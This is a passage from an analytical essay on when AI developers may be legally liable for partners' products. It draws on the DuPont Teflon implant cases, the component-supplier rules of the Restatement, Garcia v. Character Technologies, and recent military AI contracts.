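If OpenAI described its deal accurately, it kept safety software that it could update while the military was using its models, which would give it more technical power to interfere than Anthropic had. The department signed anyway, which raises a question about the government's case against Anthropic. It suggests that the department cared less about a supplier's technical power than about who decides which uses are allowed.

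### What Google and xAI agreed

Less is publicly known about the other two developers. In February 2026 Axios reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had agreed to let the military use its model Grok in classified systems for all lawful purposes. xAI has not set out limits and safeguards for the arrangement in the way OpenAI did.

In April The Information reported that Google had signed a classified agreement allowing its AI to be used for any lawful government purpose. The contract reportedly states that the system is not intended for mass surveillance of Americans, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions, and requires the company to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

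If the report is accurate, Google's wording covers the same two subjects as Anthropic's bans but gives Google little power to enforce it. "Appropriate" oversight could mean an hour of careful study or a glance at a screen, and the department would normally decide which. Google could still object in private or decline to renew the contract, but it would find it harder to show that the department had broken a promise.

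These agreements weaken the practical case for Anthropic's refusal, because the military got other models and could still use AI in classified work. But Anthropic may have influenced the terms its competitors obtained. OpenAI had to explain publicly how its contract dealt with the two uses Anthropic had refused, and it tightened the wording within days. It is hard to know whether OpenAI would have done so if Anthropic had quietly signed.

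### The cost of being able to intervene

The government punished Anthropic even though the company had almost no power over the military's copies of Claude. Anthropic could write terms, refuse to supply the next version and criticise the department in public. Its experience therefore doesn't show that developers are punished for keeping the power to intervene. A developer that gives up its technical controls to reassure a customer may still face retaliation if it keeps a contractual limit that the customer dislikes.

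The consequences of setting a limit also seem to depend on how the developer words and defends it. OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes" and tied its main limit on weapons to existing rules. It told the public that its contract protected limits similar to Anthropic's, and it gained a customer. Anthropic insisted on bans that went beyond the law and argued for them in the press. Other developers may conclude that the safest limits are those the customer already accepts, which would also be the least likely to change what the customer does.

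Commercial partners have far less power to retaliate than the Pentagon. Doctronic, which renews prescriptions in Utah, could sue its model supplier, complain publicly or take its business elsewhere, but it could not order every federal agency to drop the supplier or label it a threat to national security. When OpenAI suspended FoloToy, the toymaker found another model in about two weeks, and OpenAI probably lost very little money. The Pentagon's response is therefore poor evidence of what a developer would lose by restricting an ordinary customer.

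The argument about elected officials doesn't apply to ordinary customers such as FoloToy either, because voters don't elect their managers. A government agency that pays benefits or runs prisons could make the argument more convincingly, although courts and legislators can usually see more of its work than of a secret military operation.

Many other customers have reason to worry about sudden failure. A hospital that uses a model to watch for dangerous drug interactions needs to know that the developer will not switch it off during a night shift because of a dispute over terms. A developer can address that concern by stating its limits before the hospital signs, agreeing to give notice and time to move to another supplier, and reserving immediate suspension for urgently dangerous uses. Anthropic offered the Pentagon an orderly transition of this kind. Most commercial customers would have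 more reason to accept one, since they can't punish the supplier as a warning to others.

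## DuPont and the jaw implants

Ordinary customers cannot punish a supplier the way the Pentagon punished Anthropic, but people injured by a customer's product can sue the supplier. An AI developer may fear that the more it knows about a partner's product, the more a court will blame it if the product causes harm. US courts developed much of the relevant law in cases about machine parts and raw materials. One long series concerned Teflon, a plastic that the chemical company DuPont sold at the time for products such as frying pans and pipe insulation. A small manufacturer, Vitek, used it in jaw implants that broke up inside patients.

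### What DuPont knew and what it told Vitek

Charles Homsy, who invented the implants, worked for DuPont until 1966. He asked the company to join him in developing implants that contained Teflon, but it declined, according to the appeals decision in *Klem v. E.I. DuPont De Nemours Co* (Higginbotham, 1994). Homsy moved to a medical college and Methodist Hospital in Houston, and the next year he tried to buy Teflon from DuPont.

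According to *In re TMJ Implants* (Bowman, 1996), DuPont replied to the hospital in a March 1967 letter that it did not make Teflon for medical use and had not done the long-term studies such use required. It also cited published reports that pure Teflon implants wore badly and tended to disintegrate in load-bearing joints. DuPont would sell only if the hospital acknowledged these warnings in writing and agreed to rely on its own medical and legal judgement. The hospital signed within a week. Homsy wrote separately that DuPont's summary of the research was "crucially incomplete" and that newer work, some of it his own, had solved the earlier problems.

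Homsy, who had a doctorate in chemical engineering from MIT, developed Proplast in 1968 by mixing Teflon with carbon fibres and then heating, compressing and drying the mixture. The result was a spongy material that bone and tissue could grow into, and he founded Vitek to sell it. The jaw implant was a piece of Proplast with a film of a second kind of Teflon on one side to protect it from wear.

In 1977, after Congress had tightened the rules on medical devices, DuPont told Vitek again that it made Teflon for industrial purposes only. It required Homsy to agree to follow the FDA's regulations, including those on testing devices in people. Two FDA advisory committees later stated that long-term trials had established Proplast's safety, and the agency authorised the jaw implant in 1983.

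The following year a DuPont researcher attended a conference of oral surgeons and wrote a memo about it. At least two speakers had warned that Proplast implants were fragmenting, though they did not mention Vitek's jaw implant in particular. *Kealoha v. E.I. Du Pont De Nemours and Company* (O'Scannlain, 1996) mentions the memo but does not describe any action DuPont took in response.

By the late 1980s the film was clearly wearing away into particles. In November 1989 DuPont, worried about lawsuits, told Vitek that it would fill no more orders. The FDA ordered the implants off the market in January 1991. By then Vitek was bankrupt or close to it, and injured patients turned to DuPont for compensation.

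DuPont had known for two decades that Homsy was putting Teflon into people, and it could have stopped selling to him at any time. An earlier refusal might have achieved little, though. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Kealoha v. EI Du Pont De Nemours & Co* (1994) points out that many manufacturers sold the main kind of Teflon used in Proplast. DuPont's refusal in 1989 could not help patients who already had the implants.

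### Why the courts ruled for DuPont

The patients argued that Teflon was defective for this use and that DuPont should have warned them or their surgeons. By 1996, more than twenty federal courts had ruled for DuPont without a trial because they found that the undisputed facts were enough to decide the cases.

Bowman wrote for the majority in an appeal that combined about 280 lawsuits. In the majority's view, the defect was in the implant's design. The film was safe in many other products, and Vitek was wrong to choose it for a jaw implant. DuPont could not have prevented the failure by designing the film better, because a film with different properties would have been a different material.

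The patients answered that DuPont could foresee, and in fact knew, how Vitek would use the film. Both appeals courts considered this irrelevant. O'Scannlain approved the trial judge's reasoning that a supplier would otherwise need an expert in every customer's business and have to second-guess a customer whenever one of the supplier's employees heard of a possible problem. Cost also mattered, because each implant sold for at least $50 and contained a few cents' worth of Teflon, so DuPont earned almost nothing from the sales that exposed it to these claims.

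One of the three judges in Bowman's case dissented. The judge accepted that a supplier should not have to research every use of its product, but argued that DuPont did not need to do any research because it had read the studies and knew what Vitek was making. A chemist who had worked for DuPont for more than thirty years testified that all Teflon breaks up badly under constant pressure from sharp edges. The judge would have let a jury decide whether DuPont should have stopped selling to Vitek or given it stronger warnings.

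The dissent is right that acting on knowledge you already have takes much less effort than going out to find it. But DuPont's knowledge was less certain than the dissent suggests. The old studies were of pure Teflon, Homsy claimed to have solved the problem, and the FDA's advisers, who had seen trials of Proplast, agreed with him. DuPont's failure to share its 1984 memo is harder to excuse, because by then surgeons were reporting failures of Proplast itself, and DuPont could easily have sent Vitek and the FDA a copy.

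### Customers who know the danger

O'Scannlain also upheld DuPont's victory on a separate ground. A supplier that sells in bulk to a knowledgeable manufacturer can often rely on that manufacturer to warn the public. Courts consider how dangerous the product is, what people use it for, what warnings the supplier gave, how reliably the buyer will pass them on, how serious the harm could be, and how hard it would be for the supplier to warn every user.

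Vitek did well on most of these points. Homsy had far more experience with implants than DuPont, federal law already required Vitek to warn users, and DuPont had told Homsy in writing about the danger. Higginbotham, applying Louisiana law, likewise concluded that DuPont's warning to Vitek satisfied any duty DuPont had.

An AI developer can make the same argument about only some of its partners. Doctronic presumably knows more about medicine than the company that trained its model. But FoloToy probably knew less than OpenAI about what GPT-4o might tell a child after 50 minutes of conversation. A developer is less justified in relying on the judgement of a partner that is an expert in toys but not in language models, especially if the developer never told the partner how the model fails.

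The patients also argued that DuPont was responsible because Vitek had used the Teflon name to market the implants, but O'Scannlain rejected this too. A manufacturer may truthfully name an ingredient, and the ingredient's maker is responsible for the product only if it licensed its name or was significantly involved in designing, making or distributing the product. By the same rule, an AI developer would not be responsible for a toy just because the box names the model inside.

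The courts also expected little of the reseller, American Durafilm, which supplied Vitek because Vitek wanted less film than DuPont was willing to sell directly. Bowman agreed with the trial court that a company that only passes a product along is liable only for dangers it knows about and does not have to inspect it for hidden ones. A cloud company that resells a model might rely on this rule, although many also run the model and filter its output.

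### Substantial participation

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of US law called Restatements. They bind nobody until a court adopts them, but courts often do. Section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* deals with companies that supply parts or materials, and it makes them liable for a harmful finished product in two situations:

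- the part is itself defective, and the defect causes the harm; or
- the supplier "substantially participates" in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

In 2001 Drowota adopted section 5 for Tennessee in *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation*, a case that resembles the Uber crash. Komatsu had supplied metal presses to Sharp's microwave oven factory in Memphis. Each press had a light curtain, an infrared beam that shuts down the line when interrupted. But Sharp's layout put a robot in the beam of the last press, so the line could run only with that light curtain off. In September 1996 McArthur Davis, a 25-year-old worker, reached in to remove a piece of scrap. A colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed Davis's hand.

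A third company, Orii, had drawn the layout to Sharp's specifications. Komatsu had only sold the presses and sent a technician to install them, and the federal trial court dismissed Davis's claims against it. Volvo did more than Komatsu, because it gave Uber the access needed to switch off the car's automatic braking. No court decided whether that would count as substantial participation, because Uber settled with the victim's family.

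Under the official comments to section 5, which Drowota also adopted, a supplier participates substantially if the manufacturer invites it to design a part specifically for the product, or to help change the product so that the part will fit. It can also do so by playing a large role in choosing which part to use. Building a part to the customer's specifications is not enough, and neither is giving technical advice about the part alone. Thompson Coe's *Component Suppliers* adds that the participation must have contributed to the defect that caused the injury. Helping Sharp choose the height of a conveyor belt, for example, would not have made Komatsu responsible for the light curtain being off.

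The law firm Hodgson Russ describes a case in which a Minnesota court refused to let a motor manufacturer out of a lawsuit. The manufacturer had repeatedly consulted with a company that made home ventilators, helped design the ventilator, and recommended which motor to use. Hodgson Russ concludes that taking part in a customer's design is "inherently risky".

These categories are not always easy to tell apart in practice. Fischer (2002), a law professor who reviewed the cases, writes that the cases often look confused and contradictory on the surface. Older decisions that Bowman cites held suppliers liable because they had specially designed a part for a particular use, which is hard to distinguish from building it to a customer's specifications. The difference seems to be whether the supplier or the customer worked out what the part had to do.

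Section 5 also has critics. They object that an injured person may be left with nothing if the manufacturer is bankrupt, and that suppliers may deliberately avoid learning how customers use their parts. *The Buck Stops Here*, a Florida Bar Journal article that supports the rule, replies that any defendant can go bankrupt, and that a supplier which knows much more about a danger than its customer may still be liable.

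The reply about bankruptcy would do little for Vitek's patients. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), a paper on liability for AI, suggests pooled compensation as a supplement to lawsuits. It cites the US vaccine injury fund, which pays about 60% of its awards through settlements in which the government does not concede that the vaccine caused the injury. A supplier could also reduce the problem by requiring insurance. DuPont could have required Vitek to carry it before shipping any Teflon, and a developer could ask the same of a two-person company that wants to automate medical decisions.

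### Warnings after the sale

Suppliers sometimes discover a danger only after selling the product. Chutich (2018), in *Great N. Ins. Co. v. Honeywell Int'l, Inc*, adopted section 10 of the same Restatement for Minnesota. Under it, a supplier has to give a warning after the sale only if all of these conditions hold:

1. it knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm;
2. it can identify the people to warn, and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk;
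3. it can reach them with a warning they can act on;
4. the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The case concerned a home ventilator that caught fire in 2012, sixteen years after it was installed. McMillan Electric, which made the motor, knew of about ten other fires. But it had sold its motors only to the ventilator's manufacturer, which already knew about the fires, and it had no record of who owned the roughly 18,000 ventilators sold in the United States. The court therefore held that McMillan did not have to warn the owners, though it let other claims against the company continue.

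A developer that runs an API is in a very different position because it has an account and usually an email address for every partner. If it discovers that its model misreads doses written in a certain format, it can tell all of them the same afternoon, and most will not have known. All four conditions would seem to hold for warning partners, but they would not hold for warning patients, because only the partner can identify them. A developer that sells through a cloud company is closer to McMillan, but it can ask the cloud company to forward a message.

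In an earlier case about exploding truck wheels, the Minnesota court treated the tyre company Goodyear's voluntary warnings as a reason to find that it had a duty to warn. Chutich dropped this factor because it might encourage manufacturers to stay silent so that a court would be less likely to find that they had such a duty.

### How suppliers left the implant market

DuPont won nearly all of these cases, but it had to pay lawyers to defend it across the country. In the early 1990s, DuPont and other suppliers stopped or restricted sales of materials for permanent implants. DuPont's restrictions covered both Teflon and Dacron, a polyester that surgeons used in artificial blood vessels. Implants were a tiny market for a large chemical company, and one wave of lawsuits could cost more than many years of sales would bring in.

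Congress responded in 1998 with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act. The law lets a supplier of implant materials or parts get out of a lawsuit early, before most of the legal costs, unless the supplier also made or sold the implant, or what it supplied did not meet the agreed specifications. After a judgment against the manufacturer, a court can bring the supplier back if the supplier's negligence helped cause the harm and, for example, the manufacturer cannot pay. The law does not protect suppliers of the silicone in breast implants, which were then the subject of even larger litigation.

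Lawsuits can therefore hurt patients even when suppliers win. If developers faced hundreds of suits over medical products, they might ban medical uses, and clinics with careful systems would lose their models along with careless clinics. But AI developers have more reason to stay than DuPont had, because medicine could be a large market for them, whereas DuPont earned a few cents per implant. Congress passed the 1998 law only after suppliers had begun to leave, and it would probably want similar evidence before protecting AI companies.

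### Is a model like Teflon?

Much of the case for DuPont rested on Teflon's many uses. A general-purpose model has even more uses, and its developer, like DuPont, cannot become an expert in every customer's field. On this view, a developer that sells Doctronic the same model it sells to everyone is supplying a raw material.

The comparison is weaker if the developer adapts the model to a particular use, as Anthropic did when it trained Claude Gov for national security customers. If a developer studied Doctronic's procedures and trained a version to decide which prescriptions to renew, the model would be more like a part designed for one machine.

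DuPont's argument about design is also less useful to a developer. DuPont could not have made Teflon safe for jaws without turning it into a different material. A developer can train a model to refuse to approve prescriptions, or add a filter that blocks such approvals, and still sell much the same model to everyone else. A patient could argue that the model was defective without that safeguard. The developer would answer that some medical partners have a doctor read every approval, and that the safeguard would make the model useless to those partners.

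DuPont also lost control of its Teflon once it was shipped. A hosted model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can change it or stop supplying it at any time. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* points out that product liability traditionally depends on whether a product was defective when it was sold. The time of sale is hard to identify when a partner sends requests every second and the developer may update the model between them. But the paper argues that responsibility should shift towards the partner and its users if the partner removes the developer's safeguards.

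Botero Arcila, in *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (Journal of Tort Law, 2025), draws on the component cases to suggest five factors courts should consider. The table applies them to DuPont and to a developer that supplies Doctronic with an unmodified model through its API.

| Factor | DuPont and Vitek | A developer and Doctronic |
|---|---|---|
| Who has more expertise? | Vitek, on implants | Doctronic on medicine; the developer on how the model fails |
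| When is it most efficient to add safety measures? | When Vitek designed and tested the implant | Partly in training the model, partly in Doctronic's procedures |
| What is the setting? | Surgery, under FDA rules | Prescriptions, under an agreement with Utah |
| Should the supplier foresee the use and its risks? | DuPont knew of both | Medical use in general, yes; the removal of doctors' checks, only if someone reports it |
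| How far did the supplier take part in the harmful outcome? | It sold the material | It runs the model that produces each answer |

Foreseeability has some weight here, although both 1996 courts set it aside. Under the factors, expertise is also divided between the two companies, which was not the case with DuPont. A court that applied the factors might hold the developer responsible for errors typical of the model, such as inventing a drug interaction, and Doctronic responsible for letting such errors reach patients before anyone had read them.

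Courts may also decide that a model is not a product, in which case section 5 would not directly apply. In the 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues that the law on AI developers should rest mainly on negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. Bowman held that a supplier of safe raw materials had no duty to warn under negligence either, but a court might well expect more care from a company that can alter its product after delivery. Sayidali analyses a case against Google in which courts have begun to consider such questions. The issue is whether Google was a component maker for another company's chatbot.

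### Does oversight make a developer liable?

A cautious lawyer might advise a developer not to monitor its partners. Monitoring produces records that a plaintiff can obtain, and they may show that the developer knew of a danger and did nothing. If the developer instead advised a partner how to reduce the danger, it might appear to have taken part in the design.

The worry about records is justified. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, because evidence of what a company knew can help a plaintiff prove the case and win punitive damages. A developer that thought only about lawsuits might even prefer to make its model downloadable, although it would then have the least control over how people use it. Logs can show that a criminal used a model through an API, but victims may never be able to prove which downloadable model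 a criminal ran at home.

Volunteering to check safety can also create a new duty. Under the rule of negligent undertaking, someone who takes on a task that protects other people can be liable for doing it carelessly, for instance if others relied on it. Dow Chemical had researched the safety of silicone for Dow Corning, which made breast implants. The California Supreme Court ruled in 1998 that Dow Chemical was not liable to patients, because it could not have foreseen that mistakes in this research would injure them. In the same year, the Nevada Supreme Court upheld a finding against Dow Chemical for the same kind of work (*Dow Chemical Co. v. Mahlum*, 1999). The Nevada ruling rested on Dow Chemical having taken on duties related to safety testing, according to Casemine's *Defining Negligent Undertaking Liability in Corporate Structures*.

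A developer that tells the public it monitors its partners may run a similar risk. OpenAI, for example, said after the Kumma report that it monitors and enforces its policies. A parent who had bought a toy because of such a statement could argue that OpenAI had undertaken to check the toy. The parent would have to show that OpenAI checked carelessly and that more careful checking would have made a difference, which would be difficult if the toymaker had hidden the problem. Still, a developer would be wise to say exactly what it checks and what it leaves to others.

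The Teflon cases are much more encouraging for developers. DuPont warned Homsy twice, made him sign conditions and required him to follow the FDA's rules. No court treated this as participation in the implant's design. Higginbotham and the trial court in one of the Hawaii cases both relied on the warnings in ruling for DuPont. If DuPont had sold to Homsy without warnings or conditions, its position would probably have been worse, because it could not have shown that he understood the danger.

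Knowledge alone did not make DuPont liable either. Drowota cites an earlier Tennessee case in which a company sold a furnace knowing how the buyer planned to install it. The installation left an open pit, and a worker fell in. The court ruled for the furnace company because the buyer had designed the pit.

A developer can therefore enforce general limits without helping to design its partner's product. If it supplied Doctronic, the comments to section 5 suggest roughly the following:

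| What the developer does | Is it substantial participation? |
|---|---|
| Forbids every customer to issue prescriptions that no doctor has reviewed | Probably not; DuPont set conditions too |
| Tells Doctronic how often the model misreads doses | Probably not; this is advice about the part |
| Suspends Doctronic for breaking the rule | Probably not; it stops supplying the part |
| Recommends one of its models for renewals after studying Doctronic's procedures | Possibly; it helps choose the part |
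| Works out with Doctronic which renewals can go out unread | Probably; it helps design the product |

Some useful conversations fall between these rows. If the developer suspends Doctronic and Doctronic asks how to regain access, the developer can answer that a doctor must review every renewal. If it instead suggests that doctors review only blood thinners and patients over 75, it has begun to design the system, and a patient aged 74 may later ask why it chose that age. This advice might keep the service affordable and make it safer than a system without review. A developer that gives such specific advice should expect to be held responsible for it, and can charge enough to cover the insurance.

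A developer probably faces the greatest legal danger if it notices a problem and then ignores it. The majority in Bowman's case would protect a supplier that did this, but the dissent would not, and a jury is unlikely to sympathize with the supplier. A developer can limit the risk by deciding beforehand who reads an alert, how soon, and what happens next. It should not run a detector whose alerts nobody has time to read.

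Refusing to investigate also carries legal risks. Ramakrishnan notes that under a negligence rule a company can use its diligence as a defence, and is more likely to lose if it chose a riskier form of release without good reason. The company's lawyers can use this to argue to executives for testing and safeguards. But Ramakrishnan doubts that courts can fully remove the incentive to stay ignorant, and wants government bodies or neutral outside experts to check that developers investigate the risks of their models.

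Lawmakers could also give developers less reason to stay ignorant of how partners use their systems. In a report for Mozilla (2025), Botero Arcila proposes that companies along the supply chain share liability when they are at fault, and that the law give injured people better access to evidence and ease or shift the burden of proof. If the burden shifted, a developer with no records of its checks would struggle to show that it had been careful. Congress or a state could add a narrower protection by barring plaintiffs from using the mere fact that a developer monitored its partners, or warned one of them, as proof that it had a duty to do so. Chutich's court has already adopted much the same principle for warnings after a sale.

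## Google and Character.AI

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida applied the component-supplier rule to AI. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after months of talking to chatbots on the app Character.AI. Garcia sued Character Technologies, which ran the app, and Google, which she said had supplied the technology. The judge let both claims go ahead, but the companies agreed to settle before trial.

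### Why Google was a defendant

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, sets out Garcia's account. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas developed LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation, as engineers at Google. In 2021 they asked to release it to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had raised concerns that people would read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. Google still encouraged the two engineers to stay and keep developing the technology.

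According to Garcia, Character.AI's founders began working on their start-up while still at Google, and the model behind the app was first built there. They left Google in November 2021 and launched the app about a year later. Users talked to characters that stammered, appeared to be typing and often insisted they were real people. Some presented themselves as therapists. The app's age rating allowed children of 12 to use it until August 2024.

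Sewell started using Character.AI in April 2023 and became attached to characters from *Game of Thrones*. His parents noticed him withdrawing and took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. He died in February 2024.

Google began supplying Character Technologies with cloud computing, including specialised chips, in May 2023, and received a note that it could convert into shares. In August 2024 it agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the start-up's model, and it rehired Shazeer and De Freitas and hired several of their key employees. Garcia alleged that the founders had set up the company to get around Google's safety rules and protect its brand, and that the deal left the company a shell.

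DuPont had also declined to develop the implants that a former employee then made with its material, but it never bought what the employee made. If Garcia was right, Google benefited from a product that it could not have released under its own rules. A developer could evade its own safety policies by letting departing staff take the risk and then paying for what they had built.

Google argued in court that it was only an investor and service provider, and that Garcia had not identified any proprietary Google component in the app. After the ruling, a spokesperson called the two companies "entirely separate" and denied that Google had made or run the app or any part of it, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025).

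### A ruling on allegations

The judge, Anne Conway, was deciding only whether the case could continue. At that stage, a US judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. The courts that ruled for DuPont did so later, after the two sides had gathered evidence, and Google might also have won at that point.

Character Technologies argued that strict product liability did not apply because its app was a service. US courts also generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products. Conway distinguished what the characters said from how the company had designed the app. The app did not confirm users' ages, gave users no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from design choices like these.

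Doctronic's decision to stop having doctors check each prescription renewal in advance would also be a design choice. But Doctronic would have made it, so an injured patient would have a more obvious claim against Doctronic than against the company that trained the model.

The defendants also argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's output. At that early stage, Conway was not prepared to hold that the output was speech. Another court could decide differently, which would threaten claims about a chatbot's words more than claims about missing age checks.

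### Google as the maker of a part

Under the component-supplier rule, Google could be liable for supplying a defective part, or for substantially participating in a design that made the app defective. Conway found that Garcia had alleged enough to proceed.

Garcia said that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and the alleged defect was the human-like behaviour of the model inside the app. She also said that Character Technologies used technology similar to what Google had made public, but that alone would not have made Google a parts supplier. By the same reasoning, a developer that publishes a research method does not become a parts supplier to everyone who copies it.

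Conway relied on the cloud services in assessing Google's participation. Garcia claimed that these services were necessary to build and maintain the app, and that the app would not have been a product without Google's chips. Conway contrasted this with an earlier Florida case in which a company had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn. The court in that case held that this collaboration alone was not substantial participation in fitting the seats into the car.

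The argument about chips would have been hard to sustain at trial. A chatbot needs computing power, but it also needs electricity, and renting out computers doesn't normally give the owner any say in what the customer's program does. Garcia's own dates also weaken the argument, because when the cloud partnership began in May 2023, the app had been running for months and Sewell was already using it. If supplying computing power were enough, Amazon and Microsoft could count as parts makers for thousands of products they know nothing about.

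Garcia would have had a stronger case against Google if evidence had shown that Google's staff built the model or helped decide how it would behave in the app. The $2.7 billion deal could not have contributed to Sewell's death, since it was made about five months later, but it might have helped show how close the companies were.

Conway also allowed a negligence claim, finding that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control that risk. In the order, she did not examine Google's control separately from that of Character Technologies. That question would have mattered at trial, because a cloud supplier may be able to cut off a customer but not change its chatbot.

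### When knowledge counts

The courts in the Teflon cases treated DuPont's knowledge of the danger as largely irrelevant. Garcia made a different kind of claim, that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies' wrongdoing, and here knowledge was essential. She had to allege that:

- Character Technologies had committed a wrong;
- Google actually knew about it; and
- Google gave substantial assistance.

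Carelessness does not count as actual knowledge. In earlier fraud cases, courts ruled that a bank did not know of a customer's scheme merely because it had disregarded warning signs. But an appeals court let a claim against Wells Fargo proceed when the bank's own investigator had examined a fraudster's accounts and found unusual activity.

Conway thought Google could resemble Wells Fargo. Google's employees had studied the dangers of LaMDA, and Garcia said that Character Technologies had built its app on that model. If so, a jury might infer that Google knew its former engineers were distributing a defective product. Google could have answered that its 2021 research on an unreleased model did not show how another company's app was affecting teenagers in 2023. Garcia also alleged that Google had access to users' data, including Sewell's, though Conway noted that further evidence might disprove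 this.

Conway distinguished Google's alleged assistance from that of Twitter, which the Supreme Court had declined to hold responsible for terrorists' use of its platform. Twitter had offered the terrorists the same service as everyone else, whereas Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs.

Most partners that buy access to a standard API are more like Twitter's users. A developer that sold Doctronic the same model it sells everyone else would probably not be giving substantial assistance in this sense. The developer might be giving such assistance if it assigned engineers to the project or trained a special version of the model.

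The test for knowledge gives such a closely involved developer an incentive not to investigate. If its software flags a sudden rise in prescription renewals and nobody follows up, the developer has only ignored a warning sign. If an employee investigates and confirms that Doctronic is breaking the law by issuing prescriptions no doctor has read, the developer has actual knowledge, and continuing as before could make it an accomplice. The developer can avoid that result either by acting on what it finds or by never investigating.

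### A settlement before trial

Garcia had reached an agreement with Character.AI, its two founders and Google by 7 January 2026, according to a court filing cited in Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The defendants also settled four other cases. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies had not disclosed the terms and that the filings contained no admission of liability. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or seek to reopen the case.

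Because the case settled, no jury decided whether Google had supplied a part or whether the part was defective. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes one of Garcia's lawyers calling the 2025 ruling historic. Other plaintiffs can cite the ruling, but it does not bind other courts. The settlement is poor evidence of who would have won, because a company may pay to avoid publicity, legal costs or the release of internal documents.

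Other early lawsuits also may not determine when a model's supplier is legally responsible for a partner's product. Ramakrishnan lists several, including *Raine v. OpenAI* and *Shamblin v. OpenAI*. Those two could help establish whether a chatbot is a product, but they concern OpenAI's own chatbot, ChatGPT, rather than a partner's product.

### Negligence or product liability

Legal scholars disagree about which body of law should govern such cases. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, partly because it is flexible enough for models that people use in so many ways and because it takes better account of benefits to people other than the developer.

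Suppose a developer learns from a newspaper that Doctronic's doctors no longer check renewals in advance. It estimates that its model will now cause four serious injuries a year, costing $500,000 each on average. For $100,000, it could test the model on Doctronic's medicines, report the errors it found and prevent two of the injuries. That would avoid $1 million of harm, so a developer that did nothing would have trouble showing it had been reasonable.

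Suspending Doctronic would prevent the other two injuries, and so another $1 million of harm. But if the suspension delayed refills for 50,000 patients, costing each $50 in time and trouble, it would also do $2.5 million of harm. A court applying a negligence standard could conclude that the developer should have tested and warned but was right to keep supplying the model. Under a rule that made the developer pay for every injury, however careful it had been, it would owe $1 million for the two remaining injuries. If it earned less than that from Doctronic, it might withdraw the model, even though patients as a group would be worse off.

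Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, argues for product liability, which focuses on defects in the product rather than on a developer's often obscure internal practices. Sharkey would treat AI as a product because a developer can distribute the same defect to huge numbers of people, and would place responsibility on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply.

On this approach, a developer's duties continue after release, so it cannot test a model once and ignore dangers that appear when people use it. Sharkey suggests that the maker of an image generator might have to warn people or build safeguards after learning that customers were fine-tuning it on child sexual abuse material. The developer in the Doctronic example would have to find out how the model fails at renewals and warn Doctronic. A patient might also argue that a safer design was available, such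 as a filter that blocked blood thinner renewals a doctor had not approved.

Sharkey draws partly on *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries*, in which the Supreme Court held that makers of bare metal equipment could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that others added later. The precedent is limited because the Court was applying maritime law to equipment that required such parts, and a language model does not require a partner to remove its doctors.

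In practice, the two approaches would often require the same things of a developer. Sharkey explains that most US courts judge a product's design by weighing its risks against its usefulness, and judge warnings by whether they were reasonable. A court would therefore consider much the same facts about Doctronic under either approach.

Adapting a model for one partner could affect a developer's liability in opposite ways under different rules. Some courts treat mass-market software as a product and custom software as a service. Sharkey gives the example of an agent fine-tuned on one law firm's work, which might count as a service. If courts applied this distinction to Doctronic, a developer could escape strict product liability by tailoring its model to prescriptions, even though tailoring would give it more knowledge of the use and more influence over it. Under the component-supplier rule,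 the same work would make the developer more likely to be liable. Negligence avoids this contradiction because it applies to services too.

Ramakrishnan also sees gaps in product liability where developers release model weights openly or give selected customers private access. But negligence has a gap too, because a patient may struggle to prove what a developer did wrong while training a model. Ramakrishnan would borrow a solution from product liability. A case could go to a jury without further proof of carelessness if the model clearly failed to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect, or did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong. Inventing a doctor's approval might meet that test, but an ordinary misreading of a dose might not.

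Sharkey expects lawsuits to force out information about AI's risks, as lawsuits over medicines have done, while Ramakrishnan fears they will discourage developers from looking for those risks. Drug companies already have to submit trial results to the FDA and update their labels when new dangers emerge, so they cannot easily remain ignorant. AI developers have had more freedom not to investigate. Both scholars want regulation as well as lawsuits, and a duty to report serious incidents would make it harder for a developer to benefit from not knowing about them.

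### Proposals to change the law

Lawmakers could settle some of these questions without waiting for another trial. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risks, published a model bill for US states. Under the bill, the developer of a frontier AI model, one of the most advanced, would count as its manufacturer unless someone else had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. Doctronic could stop using doctors without altering the model, so the developer would still count as the manufacturer.

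The bill would let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable, which normally means an injured person can collect the full amount from any one of them. If Doctronic went bankrupt, as Vitek did, the developer might have to pay Doctronic's share as well as its own. The bill would also cancel contract terms that shift a frontier developer's liability onto its business customers. A patient would still have to show that the model was defective. To decide that, a court would consider the developer's testing, its security measures and the means it provided for human control.

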